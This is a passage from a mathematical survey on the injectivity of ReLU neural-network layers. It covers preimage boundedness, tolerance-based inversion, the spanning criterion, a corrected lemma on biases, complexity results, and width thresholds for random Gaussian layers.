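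The plotted counts run from about 300 to 1,000 positive outputs, so the images activated less than a third of the layer. Behrmann and colleagues assumed that the preimage was a single point if at least 784 outputs were positive, which is true whenever the active rows have rank 784. Between 723 and 784 positive outputs, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded. Below 723, all were unbounded.

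The width of the unbounded range is surprising. At 300 positive outputs, the kernel of W₊ has at least 484 dimensions, and the layer has 3,200 inactive units. If their rows pointed in independent random directions within the kernel, with opposite directions equally likely, they would almost certainly surround the origin, and the preimage would be bounded. When the preimage is unbounded, some change to the image leaves every active pre-activation unchanged and raises none of the 3,200 others. Within the kernel, the inactive rows must therefore all lie on or to one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Some tendency to point the same way is expected, since the same image leaves all of these units inactive, but the experiment does not show how much of it comes from training. The program also counts a preimage as unbounded when it finds no suitable weights, so it would count a solver failure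 as an unbounded preimage.

In initial experiments, Behrmann and colleagues looked for altered images with the same activation as the original. They found bounded preimages only when the equations already fixed the image so closely that any alteration was imperceptible. In this network, therefore, the inequalities made some preimages bounded, but this did little to limit how far an image could change.

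### Why a rounded activation usually has no preimage

If a layer has more units (m) than inputs (n), almost every target vector has an empty preimage, even among vectors without negative entries. The layer is affine on each cell, so it maps each cell to a set of at most n dimensions. There are finitely many cells, so together these sets have zero volume in the m-dimensional output space.

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove a similar result for networks with any number of layers. Generative adversarial networks pair a generator, which produces images or other data, with a second network that learns to distinguish them from real examples. When the generator has fewer inputs than outputs, the images it can produce have zero volume in the space of all images. Arjovsky and Bottou use this to explain why training is unstable.

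Even rounding can therefore make a preimage empty. With c = 1, the input (1/3, 1/3) gives the output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Rounding to two decimals gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which no input produces because its entries add up to 0.99 instead of 1. In the MNIST layer, an image with 900 positive outputs gives 900 equations for 784 pixels. At least 116 of these equations are redundant, and small independent errors in the outputs will generally make the system inconsistent.

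Errors do not always have this effect. If the active rows are linearly independent, the equations have solutions whatever the positive values are. For example, the outputs (2, 0, 0) and (2.01, 0, 0) both have a segment as their preimage. Errors in the zero entries matter more, because they can turn an inequality into an equation. Replacing one zero in (2, 0, 0) with a small positive value shrinks the segment to a point, and replacing both zeros with 0.01 makes the preimage empty.

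A tolerance solves the problem. Lei and colleagues accept any input whose output differs from the target by at most ε in each entry. Writing wᵢ for row i of W, the constraints are

yᵢ − ε ≤ wᵢx + bᵢ ≤ yᵢ + ε if yᵢ > ε, and wᵢx + bᵢ ≤ yᵢ + ε if yᵢ ≤ ε.

The second case has no lower bound, because an output of 0 is close enough to the target. The accepted inputs still form a polyhedron, so a linear program can find one of them. When the size of the error is unknown, Lei and colleagues start with a small ε and multiply it by a fixed factor until the linear program has a solution.

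For the rounded output (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), the smallest tolerance ε that gives a solution is 1/300, and the only solution is then the original input, (1/3, 1/3). With ε = 0.01, the solutions fill a triangle with corners (0.34, 0.32), (0.32, 0.34) and (0.34, 0.34). With a larger tolerance, a solution is more likely to exist, but the recovered input can be further from the original.

The choice of ε also determines which units count as active. If noise turns a zero output into a positive one larger than ε, the program requires a positive pre-activation that the true input does not produce, and there may be no solution. If ε is larger than a true positive output, that unit loses its lower bound, and a bounded solution set can become unbounded. As long as the same units count as active, the tolerance does not affect whether a non-empty solution set is bounded, because the conditions on d stay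 the same.

Lei and colleagues also propose a program that can be solved without knowing which units are active. It keeps only the upper bounds, which hold for active and inactive units alike, and maximises the sum of the pre-activations, each weighted by its observed output. This weighting pushes units with large outputs towards their upper bounds and gives a small false positive little influence.

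### Limits on pixel values

The tests so far allow inputs to be any real numbers, but the pixels of an image usually lie between 0 and 1. Adding the inequalities 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 confines every preimage to a cube, so none is unbounded. The new rows are the coordinate vectors and their negatives, which are omnidirectional because they surround the origin, whatever the weights are. For the single unit with pre-activation x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, the preimage of 0 shrinks from a half-plane to a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), which covers three quarters of the unit square.

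Pixel limits would make all the unbounded preimages in the MNIST count bounded, since that test did not include them. Behrmann and colleagues did include them in a separate search for images of one digit with the same activation as an image of another. With limits in place, the size of a preimage is more useful to know than whether it is bounded. Minimising and maximising each pixel takes 2n linear programs for n pixels, or 1,568 for an MNIST image, and gives the range of values each pixel can take without changing the activation.

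*Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) argues for studying layers on bounded sets of inputs, because practitioners normally rescale their data before training. A layer can send different inputs to different outputs on such a set without doing so everywhere. Later layers receive only non-negative inputs, but their preimages can still be unbounded. For example, the non-negative solutions of x₁ − x₂ = 1 form a ray. If the network's original inputs are bounded, however, the inputs to every later layer are bounded too.

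Limits on the inputs can also reduce a preimage to a point with far fewer than n active units. Suppose a layer consists of the single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) and its output is 1. Without limits, the preimage is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, only (0, 0) remains, because neither input can fall to compensate for a rise in the other. The same can happen in images with many completely black pixels, such as handwritten digits on a black background. A black pixel can only become brighter, so each one rules out half of the directions in which the image could otherwise change. Because many of their pixels lie exactly on a limit, the argument that inequalities almost never determine an input does not apply to these images.

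## Layers in which every output has only one input

The MNIST layer that Behrmann and colleagues trained had 3,500 units for 784 input dimensions, yet many of its outputs had unbounded preimages. Extra units alone therefore do not make a layer injective. A layer that is injective on all of Rⁿ must map any two distinct points to different outputs, even points that look nothing like an image.

### The spanning criterion

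Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, gave the exact condition for layers without biases. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved it for layers with any biases. A ReLU layer is injective on Rⁿ exactly when, at every input x,

the rows of W whose pre-activation at x is at least 0 span Rⁿ.

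Rows span Rⁿ if n of them are linearly independent. Rows with a pre-activation of exactly 0 also count. For example, in the layer that computes max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), neither unit is active at x = 0, yet no other input gives the output (0, 0). Away from the hyperplanes, no pre-activation is 0, so only the active rows count. Checking one such input in each full-dimensional cell is enough, because a small step off a hyperplane can remove rows from those that count but cannot add any.

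To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that at some x the rows with nonnegative pre-activations do not span Rⁿ. Then some nonzero vector d is perpendicular to all of them. Moving x a short distance along d leaves their pre-activations unchanged, and the other pre-activations stay negative. The output does not change, so the layer is not injective.

Every output of a ReLU layer has only one input if, at every point in Rⁿ, the rows of the units whose pre-activation is at least 0 span Rⁿ. To prove this, suppose two different inputs x and x′ have the same output, and take any unit whose pre-activation is at least 0 at their midpoint. If the unit's output at x and x′ is positive, its pre-activation is the same at both. If its output is 0, its pre-activation is at most 0 at both, and since the average of the two is at least 0, both are exactly 0. In either case, the unit's row is perpendicular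 to x − x′. The rows of all such units are therefore perpendicular to the same nonzero vector, so they cannot span Rⁿ.

Puthawala and colleagues call a spanning set of such rows a directed spanning set. In *Injectivity of ReLU-layers*, Haider, Ehler and Balazs call the rows of W a rectifying frame if the rows meet the criterion. In signal processing, a frame in Rⁿ is a set of vectors that spans the space, with bounds on how evenly it does so.

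*Mapping properties of neural networks*, a set of lecture slides by Lassas (2024), gives an example of a layer that fails the criterion. The layer has two inputs, no biases, and four rows of length 1 at angles of 22.5°, 112.5°, −112.5° and −22.5°. A unit is active when the input lies within 90° of its row. Most inputs activate at least two units, but those between 112.5° and 157.5° activate only the unit whose row is at 112.5°. An input can therefore move within this wedge, perpendicular to that row, without changing the output. The same happens in the mirror-image wedge, so the criterion fails on a quarter of the plane.

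If every set of n rows is linearly independent, the criterion is met exactly when at least n units are active at every input off the hyperplanes.

### At least two units per input

The minimum width follows from comparing two opposite inputs far from the origin. Take inputs tu and −tu, where t is large and the direction u is not perpendicular to any nonzero row. A unit with row w and bias b has pre-activations t(w·u) + b and −t(w·u) + b at these inputs. If w is nonzero and t is large enough, the bias does not affect either sign, so the unit is active at exactly one of the two inputs. The criterion requires at least n active units at each input, so m ≥ 2n.

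Puthawala and colleagues state this bound for layers without biases, but the argument shows that it holds for any biases. The argument also shows that an injective layer remains injective when all its biases are set to zero, because far from the origin the biases don't affect which units are active.

A layer with exactly 2n units can be injective. Puthawala and colleagues take an invertible n × n matrix B and a diagonal matrix D with positive diagonal entries, and stack B on top of −DB. In the simplest case both are the identity matrix, and the layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The first half of the output keeps the positive entries of x and the second half keeps the sizes of the negative ones, so

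x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

In the general case, the same subtraction recovers Bx after undoing the scaling:

Bx = ReLU(Bx) − D⁻¹ReLU(−DBx).

Multiplying by B⁻¹ then gives x. For example, let B have the rows (1, 2) and (1, −1), and let D have the diagonal entries 2 and 3. The input (−1, 3) has Bx = (5, −4), so the layer's output is (5, 0, 0, 12). Dividing the last two entries by 2 and 3 gives (0, 4), and subtracting this from the first two entries, (5, 0), recovers Bx = (5, −4). The only solution of x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 and x₁ − x₂ = −4 is (−1, 3).

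Apart from the order of the rows, every injective layer of width 2n has this form. Without biases, exactly n units must be active on each side of the origin, and their rows must be linearly independent. When an input crosses one unit's hyperplane, that unit switches on or off, so another must switch the opposite way at the same place to keep n units active. The two units therefore share a hyperplane and face opposite ways, so one row is a negative multiple of the other. The same is true with biases, because removing them from an injective layer leaves it injective.

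A layer with n inputs and more than 2n units can be injective without any opposite pairs of rows. For example, a layer with two inputs is injective if it has five rows spaced evenly around a circle, because any half-plane whose edge passes through the origin and misses all five rows contains at least two of them. Independent random rows almost never form opposite pairs, so a random layer with more than one input needs more than 2n units to be injective.

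### A claim about biases that holds in one direction

According to Lemma 1 in the October 2021 revision of Puthawala and colleagues' paper, a layer with biases is injective exactly when it is injective after we replace the weight rows that have negative biases with zeros and set all the biases to zero.

The "if" direction is correct. Suppose that, at every x, the retained rows with w·x ≥ 0 span Rⁿ. These rows have nonnegative biases, so their pre-activations also satisfy w·x + b ≥ 0, and the original layer meets the spanning criterion.

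The "only if" direction is false. Take the layer with two inputs and the units

ReLU(x₁ + 1), ReLU(x₂ + 1), ReLU(−x₁ − 1) and ReLU(−x₂ − 1).

The layer's weight matrix stacks the identity on its negative, and its biases are (1, 1, −1, −1). Subtracting the third output from the first gives x₁ + 1, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives x₂ + 1, so the layer is injective. The lemma keeps only the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The remaining layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and it is not injective because it sends every input with two negative coordinates to (0, 0).

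The proof of the lemma does not account for positive biases near the origin. Units with negative biases are inactive there, as the lemma assumes, but units with positive biases are active whichever way their rows point, so more rows are available than the lemma includes.

The claim also appears in the journal version, *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2022). Froese and colleagues attribute it to Lemma 3 of that paper and give a counterexample with one input and two units, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x). Lassas still presents the claim as an equivalence in his 2024 slides.

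For layers of width 2n, the exact condition on the biases is simple. Each opposite pair consists of units ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(−ds + b′), where s = w·x and d > 0. The first has a pre-activation of at least 0 when s ≥ −b, and the second when s ≤ b′/d. These two ranges cover every value of s exactly when

b′ + db ≥ 0.

The layer is injective if and only if every pair meets this condition. In the counterexample, d = 1, b = 1 and b′ = −1, so the sum is exactly 0. Raising the two negative biases to −0.5 makes the sum positive, and the lemma still gives the wrong answer, so its failure does not depend on the sum being exactly 0. Lowering them to −1.5 makes both units of a pair output 0 whenever s is between −1.5 and −1, so the layer does lose information.

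The lemma is reliable for layers whose biases do not have both signs. If no bias is negative, the lemma keeps every row, and the comparison far from the origin shows that the layer can be injective only if it is also injective without its biases. If no bias is positive, only units with zero bias can be active close to the origin, so their rows must meet the criterion on their own for the layer to be injective. A trained layer will usually have biases of both signs, so the lemma can prove that it is injective but cannot disprove it.

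### Injectivity on a bounded domain

Real data occupy only part of Rⁿ, so *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* restricts the spanning criterion to a chosen domain, requiring the rows to span Rⁿ only at inputs in that domain. If the domain is convex, this is enough for injectivity there, because the midpoint used in the proof also lies in the domain.

The converse holds on any convex domain with an interior. Haider, Ehler and Balazs prove it for open domains and for strictly convex ones, such as a ball, whose boundaries contain no straight segments. They conclude that the criterion is only sufficient on the non-negative part of a ball, which has flat sides. To prove the general case, suppose the rows fail to span Rⁿ at a boundary point. Moving that point slightly inwards keeps every negative pre-activation negative, so no new row joins the list, and the rows still fail to span. The input can then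 move from this interior point without changing the output. The criterion is therefore exact for images whose pixels range from 0 to 1 and, contrary to their conclusion, for the non-negative part of a ball.

If the domain is not convex, a layer can meet the criterion without being injective. Consider the units ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x) on a domain containing only 0 and 1. At each input, one pre-activation is exactly 0, so that unit's row counts and spans R¹. Yet both inputs give the output (0, 0). The criterion fails at the midpoint, 0.5, which is outside the domain. Raising both biases by any positive amount separates the two inputs, in line with a theorem in the same paper that covers domains of any shape.

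### How low the biases can go

On a bounded domain, a layer can be injective with fewer than the 2n units otherwise required. Suppose every row of W has norm 1 and every input lies in a ball of radius r around the origin. If each bias equals r, no pre-activation is negative on the ball, so the ReLU has no effect and the layer is an affine map. It is then injective whenever W has rank n, which is possible with only n units. It is more useful to know how small the biases can be before two inputs produce the same output.

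Haider, Ehler and Balazs subtract the bias instead of adding it, so their "maximal bias" is the lowest bias in the notation y = max(Wx + b, 0). Their earlier paper, *Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction*, computes this bias for two regular arrangements of rows on the unit ball. For three rows in the plane, 120° apart, the lowest common bias is 1/2. The inputs that need the highest bias are the rows themselves. When x equals one row, the other two have w·x = −1/2, so with any lower bias only one unit is active. This layer has three units for two input dimensions, fewer than injectivity on the whole plane would require.

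For four rows in three dimensions that point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the lowest common bias is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The worst inputs lie opposite the midpoint between two rows, where both of those rows have w·x = −1/√3. With a lower bias, both units would be inactive there, leaving only two active rows, too few to span three dimensions. At the tip of one row, the other three have w·x = −1/3, so they stay active at this bias.

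The two examples fit a general formula. The criterion fails at x exactly when some hyperplane H through the origin contains every row with a pre-activation of at least 0, which means that every row outside H has w·x < −b. On the unit ball, the largest w·x among the rows outside H can fall as low as −δ, where δ is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of those rows. The lowest common bias is therefore the largest such δ over all hyperplanes spanned by n − 1 rows. With the three rows in the plane, each such H contains one row, and the segment between the other two is at distance 1/2 from the origin. With n linearly independent rows, H leaves out just one row, at distance 1. The lowest common bias is 0 exactly when the layer is injective on all of Rⁿ without biases.

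The number of hyperplanes to check grows quickly with n, so the 2023 paper estimates suitable biases from a single polytope, the convex hull of the rows. This works if the rows are omnidirectional, meaning that the origin lies inside the hull. The cones from the origin through the facets then fill the space. The rows at the corners of a facet span Rⁿ, so it is enough to keep their pre-activations at or above 0 within that facet's cone. For each row, the method finds the lowest value of w·x over the parts of the ball in the cones of facets that have that row as a corner, and sets the bias to offset that value. The resulting biases are 1/2 and 1/√3 in the two regular examples.

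The estimate guarantees injectivity, but a layer with lower biases may also be injective if other rows still determine the input. The best choice of biases may also not be unique. In an opposite pair, for example, one bias can fall as long as the other rises to compensate. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* identifies a unique maximal bias only under extra assumptions on the rows and the domain, and offers sampling inputs from the domain as a second way to approximate it. A sample can miss the input where injectivity comes closest to failing, so sampling alone gives weaker assurance than a calculation over the whole domain.

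On a ball of radius r, the required biases grow in proportion to r. The 2023 paper divides by r instead of multiplying, which gives biases that are too low when r is greater than 1. On a disc of radius 2, the layer with three rows needs a bias of 1. Dividing would give 0.25, and at the input equal to twice one of the rows, the other two units would have pre-activation −0.75.

For fixed biases, we can also find the largest set where the criterion holds. It is the union, over all choices of n linearly independent rows, of the polyhedra on which those rows all have pre-activations of at least 0. For the three rows in the plane with bias 1/2, this set is the whole plane except for three wedges that point inwards and touch the unit disc at the tips of the rows. The layer is injective on any convex part of this set, so it can stay injective for larger inputs in some directions than in others.

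### Why deciding injectivity is hard

Checking the criterion at a single input takes one pass through the layer and one rank computation. Checking it at every input is harder because the number of cells can be exponential. Puthawala and colleagues left open whether a method could avoid examining every cell. They noted that the problem resembles computing the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of rows, which is NP-hard.

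Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a layer is injective is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For injectivity, an input at which the rows fail to span Rⁿ is such a proof. A coNP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. The same result holds for networks with any fixed number of layers.

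The hardness proof turns a problem about directed graphs, which are sets of vertices joined by arrows, into a question about a layer. The graph problem is to decide whether we can disconnect a graph by removing a set of arrows that contains no directed cycle. A graph is connected here if we can travel between any two vertices while ignoring the directions of the arrows. Froese and colleagues show that the graph problem is NP-hard by a reduction from a colouring problem. In the colouring problem, we must give each vertex one of two colours so that no listed group of three has only one colour.

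An input to the layer lists the heights of the vertices of a directed graph. One vertex is fixed at height 0, so a graph with n + 1 vertices gives n input coordinates. Each arrow from u to v gives a unit ReLU(xᵤ − xᵥ) with no bias, which is active when the arrow points downhill. If all the heights differ, the arrows of the inactive units point uphill. These arrows cannot form a cycle, because a path that only climbs never returns to its start.

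The rows of the downhill arrows span Rⁿ exactly when those arrows connect all the vertices. If they leave a group of vertices disconnected from the rest, we can raise every vertex in that group by the same small amount without changing the height difference along any downhill arrow, and the output stays the same. So if the layer is not injective, removing some set of uphill arrows disconnects the graph. Conversely, for any set of arrows without a cycle, we can choose heights that make all of them point uphill. Other arrows may point uphill too, but removing them as well cannot reconnect the graph. So the layer is injective exactly when the answer to the graph question is no.

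A graph whose vertices have heights defines a ReLU layer in which each arrow is a unit that computes the ReLU of the height at its start minus the height at its end. Three vertices in a ring, with arrows from a to b, b to c and c to a, give a layer that is not injective. With c fixed at height 0, the units are ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−a). At a = −2 and b = −1, the output is (0, 0, 2), and changing b to −1.5 leaves it the same. A path from a to b to c with arrows in both directions gives an injective layer. In each pair of opposite arrows, one unit is active whenever the two heights differ, and its value gives the difference, so the output determines a and b. This layer has four units for two inputs, and two units per input is the minimum for injectivity.

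This construction uses only weights of 0, 1 or −1 and biases of 0, so deciding injectivity is hard even with simple numbers. The result describes the worst case, and many layers are easy to settle. A layer is not injective on Rⁿ if some input gives fewer than n pre-activations of at least 0. A layer without biases is injective if its weight vectors include n opposite pairs with linearly independent directions.

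Froese and colleagues also give an algorithm that is fast when the number of inputs, n, is small, even if the layer has many units. Its running time is (n + 1)ⁿ times a polynomial in the size of the layer. With five inputs and 1,000 units, (n + 1)ⁿ is 7,776, whereas the mⁿ bound on the work of going through every cell is 10¹⁵. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, (n + 1)ⁿ is more than 10²²⁶⁹.

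A search based on Helly's theorem achieves this running time. The theorem implies that if finitely many half-spaces in n dimensions have no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of them have none. The search first uses a linear program to look for an input at which every pre-activation is negative. If one exists, the layer is not injective. Otherwise, by Helly's theorem, some n + 1 or fewer units cannot all have negative pre-activations at the same input, so at least one of their rows counts at every input. The search tries each of these rows in turn.

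After choosing a row, the search looks for an input at which every row outside the span of the chosen rows has a negative pre-activation. If one exists, the layer is not injective, because the rows that count at that input span fewer than n dimensions. If none exists, the search again has at most n + 1 rows to try, each linearly independent of those already chosen. A branch ends without a collision once it has n independent rows. If every branch ends this way, the layer is injective. There are at most (n + 1)ⁿ branches, since each of the n steps has at most n + 1 options.

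Froese and colleagues also concluded that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of units, m, at a rate of 2^Ω(m), meaning at least 2 to the power of some constant multiple of m. That bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the bound is no longer supported. The coNP-completeness result still holds because it did not rely on the hypothesis. The refutation does not in itself give a faster test for injectivity. The proof of the lower bound converts logic problems into questions about layers, and using a faster 3-SAT algorithm to test layers would require a conversion in the other direction.

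## How wide a random layer must be to keep all inputs apart

A layer with n inputs and 2n units can be injective if its weight rows form opposite pairs, but random rows need more units. The standard model for studying how many are needed uses independent Gaussian (bell-curve) weights with mean zero and no biases, and lets n grow while the expansion ratio m/n, the number of units per input, stays fixed. For large n, such a layer is almost never injective below a certain ratio and almost always injective above it. Xie proved in October 2026 that this threshold exists, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698. The lengths of the rows do not affect which units are active, so the result holds whenever the rows point in independent, uniformly random directions.

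### Counting active units

With probability 1, any n rows of a Gaussian matrix are linearly independent, so by the spanning criterion the layer is injective exactly when every nonzero input activates at least n units. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number leaves the same units active, so only the input's direction matters. Inputs on the hyperplanes, where some pre-activations are zero, need no separate check. Xie shows that a small step can make all of an input's zero pre-activations negative without changing the sign of any other, so a nearby input off the hyperplanes has the same active units.

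In any fixed direction, each unit is active with probability 1/2, so on average m/2 units are active. An expansion ratio slightly above 2 is therefore enough for a fixed input to be the only one that produces its output. For n = 784 and a ratio of 2.1, the layer has 1,646 units. On average 823 of them are active, and at least 784 are active about 97% of the time. The probability of failure falls exponentially as n grows.

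Injectivity needs a wider layer because it depends on the direction with the fewest active units, which we can choose after seeing the weights. By Cover's theorem (1965), the probability that some direction makes k random units all inactive equals the probability of at most n − 1 heads in k − 1 coin tosses. This is exactly 1/2 when k = 2n, and for large n it is close to 1 when k is a few per cent lower. We can therefore almost always find a direction that makes a chosen set of nearly 2n units inactive. This direction does not depend on the remaining units, so about half of them are active, or roughly (m − 2n)/2. If m is less than 4n, this is fewer than n, and the layer is not injective.

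This argument gives Xie's lower bound of 4 on the threshold. In *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2024), Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues had obtained only 3 from Cover's theorem, because they allowed for all the remaining units being active.

### Early bounds and a failed prediction

Puthawala and colleagues had already shown that a large random layer is almost never injective below a ratio of 3.3 and almost always injective above 10.5. One way to get an upper bound is to calculate the expected number of activation patterns that occur with fewer than n active units. There are Σ C(m, j) conceivable patterns of this kind, where j runs from 0 to n − 1 and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Each pattern occurs in some direction with probability 2¹⁻ᵐ Σ C(m − 1, j), with the same range for j. For large n, the product of these two numbers tends to zero if

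H₂(n/m) < 1/2, where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This holds for ratios above about 9.09, consistent with the bound of 9.091 that Maillard and colleagues credit to Paleka and Clum. The method overestimates the width needed because a few unusual weight matrices can have very many such patterns and raise the average.

Paleka and Clum, together with Bandeira and Mixon, also predicted a threshold of 8.34. They studied the pre-activations Wx, which fill a random n-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional space as x varies. The layer is injective if this subspace contains no nonzero vector with fewer than n positive entries. Such vectors fill a union of orthants, the higher-dimensional version of quadrants. Standard formulas give the average Euler characteristic of the subspace's intersection with this union, but not the probability that the two meet. For a shape made of flat pieces,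 the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, and so on. It is 0 for an empty set and 1 for a single convex piece, so its average seemed a reasonable substitute for the probability.

Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues disproved the prediction by showing that a large random layer is almost always injective above 7.65. Between 7.65 and 8.34, the intersection is almost always empty, yet its average Euler characteristic is exponentially large. Rare weight matrices with very large Euler characteristics must therefore account for the average.

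### A problem from statistical physics

Maillard and colleagues derived their bound by connecting injectivity to the spherical perceptron, a model that physicists have studied since the 1980s. A perceptron classifies patterns by the sign of a weighted sum, and in the spherical version the weight vector has length 1. The input direction acts as the perceptron's weights, and the rows of W are the patterns, all of which should get a negative sum. Each active unit therefore counts as an error. When W has up to about 2n rows, some perceptron makes no errors. The ReLU layer is injective when even the best perceptron makes at least n errors.

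Physicists treat the number of errors as an energy and look for its minimum with methods developed for spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with random interactions. One of these, the replica method, gives a sequence of approximations that describe the correlations between good directions in increasing detail. The simplest approximation gives a threshold of 7.65. Maillard and colleagues proved that this value is an upper bound using Gordon's min–max theorem, which replaces a problem about a random matrix with a simpler one about random vectors. The most detailed approximation predicts a threshold between 6.6979 and 6.6982, but the replica method is not rigorous. Another non-rigorous calculation suggested that the threshold is at least 5.32.

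Stojnic (2024), in *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates*, studied the same perceptron using random duality theory instead and obtained 7.4486, 6.7157 and 6.7004 at successive levels of refinement. According to Xie, the first figure comes from a valid sufficient condition for injectivity. The other two depend on assumptions that Stojnic's equations do not establish by themselves.

### Xie's proof

Let H(u) be the number of active units in direction u. Instead of working with the minimum of H directly, Xie starts with a soft minimum:

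−(1/β) log(average of e^(−βH(u)) over all directions u).

The larger β is, the more weight the average gives to directions with few active units. Suppose one direction in a million has 800 active units and all others have many more. For large β, the soft minimum is then about 800 + 13.8/β, where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million.

The soft minimum could miss the true minimum if directions with values near the minimum filled too little of the sphere. Xie rules this out by showing that directions whose values are within δn of the minimum almost always fill at least a fraction e^(−Cn) of the sphere, where C depends on δ but not on n. A small shift from the worst direction for injectivity gives nearly all the inactive units clearly negative pre-activations, so these units stay inactive throughout a small region around the new direction. The soft minimum therefore exceeds the true minimum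 by at most about δ + C/β per input coordinate, and this gap can be made as small as we like.

We still need to calculate the soft minimum for large n. We must take the logarithm before averaging over the weights, so the result depends on how the counts in different directions are related. Averaging e^(−βH(u)) first gives ((1 + e^(−β))/2)ᵐ, and the resulting estimate of the minimum tends to zero as β grows. This is because, for large β, the average comes mostly from rare weight matrices that leave every unit inactive in a given direction, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

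Nearby directions share many active units. If two directions are 60° apart, a given unit is active in both with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if its activity in one were independent of its activity in the other. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Xie's formula uses hierarchies in which directions form clusters, the clusters form larger clusters, and so on. A trial specifies the possible overlaps and their probabilities, and a sequence of one-dimensional Gaussian averages turns these into an estimate. The formula is called variational because it optimises over all trials, with any number of levels.

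The simplest trials have no hierarchy. If G is a standard normal variable, they show that for every χ > 0

threshold ≤ (1 + 1/(2χ)) / E[min(max(G, 0)²/(2χ), 1)],

where E denotes the expected value. The best choice of χ is about 0.63, which makes the numerator 1.793 and the denominator 0.2345. Dividing them gives the earlier bound of 7.65.

One half of the proof shows that no direction has fewer active units per input coordinate than a trial predicts, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. Xie gradually changes the real layer into the trial's hierarchical model, whose soft minimum is known, and tracks the effect of the change. This is difficult because sampled directions may follow a mixture of several correlation patterns. The error term has the right sign within each pattern, but differences between patterns add a term that can have either sign. Xie removes this term by adding auxiliary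 random fields, tuned so that all the patterns respond in the same way on average.

The other half of the proof shows that the best trial does not underestimate the minimum. Xie compares a layer with n inputs to one with a few more inputs and proportionally more units. Restricting the larger layer to a random n-dimensional subspace gives inputs and weights with the same statistics as those of the smaller layer, because Gaussian rows remain Gaussian. The difference between the two soft minima depends only on the overlaps between directions. A small random perturbation forces these overlaps into a hierarchy where the two smallest overlaps among any three directions are equal. Because the trials can approximate every such hierarchy, each added input raises the soft minimum by no more than the best trial allows.

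Together, the two halves give e(α), the exact limit of the minimum number of active units divided by n at ratio α. The function e is convex, never decreases and starts at zero, so it crosses 1 at a single ratio, which is the threshold. This proves the main conjectures of Maillard and colleagues about the threshold. The case exactly at the threshold remains open.

### Proved bounds and the value 6.698

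Xie's proof gives an exact formula, but evaluating it to several decimals is a separate problem. Every trial gives an upper bound on the threshold if we control the rounding errors. Xie did this for a hierarchy with one level, in which good directions either almost coincide or are about 39° apart. Exact arithmetic shows that e(7) is greater than 1.06, so the threshold is below 7. Cover's theorem shows that it is at least 4.

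Ordinary computer arithmetic gives tighter values. Xie obtained 6.7157 with one level, 6.7004 with two, 6.6987 with four, and 6.6981 with both eight and sixteen. The first two match Stojnic's refined estimates, so Xie's theorem supports those estimates as upper bounds, apart from rounding errors. A better trial could still lower the value, and no proof rules out a threshold of, say, 5. A threshold that low seems unlikely, because the values have almost stopped falling and agree with the replica prediction.

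For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the ratios correspond to these widths:

| Expansion ratio | Units | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 2,587 | lower bound by Puthawala and colleagues |
| 4 | 3,136 | lower bound by Xie |
| 6.698 | about 5,251 | numerical estimate of the threshold |
| 7 | 5,488 | upper bound by Xie |
| 7.65 | 5,998 | upper bound by Maillard and colleagues |
| 8.34 | 6,539 | disproved prediction |
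| 10.5 | 8,232 | upper bound by Puthawala and colleagues |

These widths are only a guide, because the theorem describes the limit of large n and gives no estimate of the error at n = 784. Xie's bound on random variation implies that, with 5,251 units, the minimum number of active units is within 100 of its average at least 95% of the time. The bound does not determine whether that average is above or below 784.

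### Deep random networks

A second layer only has to separate the outputs of the first, which form an n-dimensional set in a much larger space. This takes fewer units than separating all the points of that space. Applying the single-layer threshold to each layer in turn would require a total expansion factor of about 45 for two layers and 300 for three. Maillard and colleagues cite a much better result by Paleka and Clum, in which the width of layer L only has to grow in proportion to L log L.

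*Deep ReLU networks* (Stojnic, 2024) calculates widths for specific depths, with each earlier layer as narrow as the method allows. To separate all pairs of inputs, which the paper calls strong injectivity, it requires every nonzero input to activate at least 2n units in the last layer. The number is 2n rather than n because two inputs can have different activation patterns in the earlier layers. The difference between those layers' outputs for the two inputs can therefore lie in a space of up to 2n dimensions, and showing that the difference is zero takes 2n equations. The paper also gives widths for weak injectivity, which requires only n active units, though its summary swaps the two definitions.

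| Layers | Width of last layer divided by n, at least n active units | Same, at least 2n active units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 8.27 | 12.35 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 17.13 |
| 4 | 10.12 | not given |

These are all upper bounds. A refined calculation lowers the bound of 12.35 to 12.18. Under the weaker condition, the second, third and fourth layers expand by factors of 1.23, 1.15 and 1.07. Stojnic concludes from this that four layers are nearly enough to reach the point where no further expansion is needed. Under the condition that separates all pairs, the second and third layers still expand by factors of 1.84 and 1.39.

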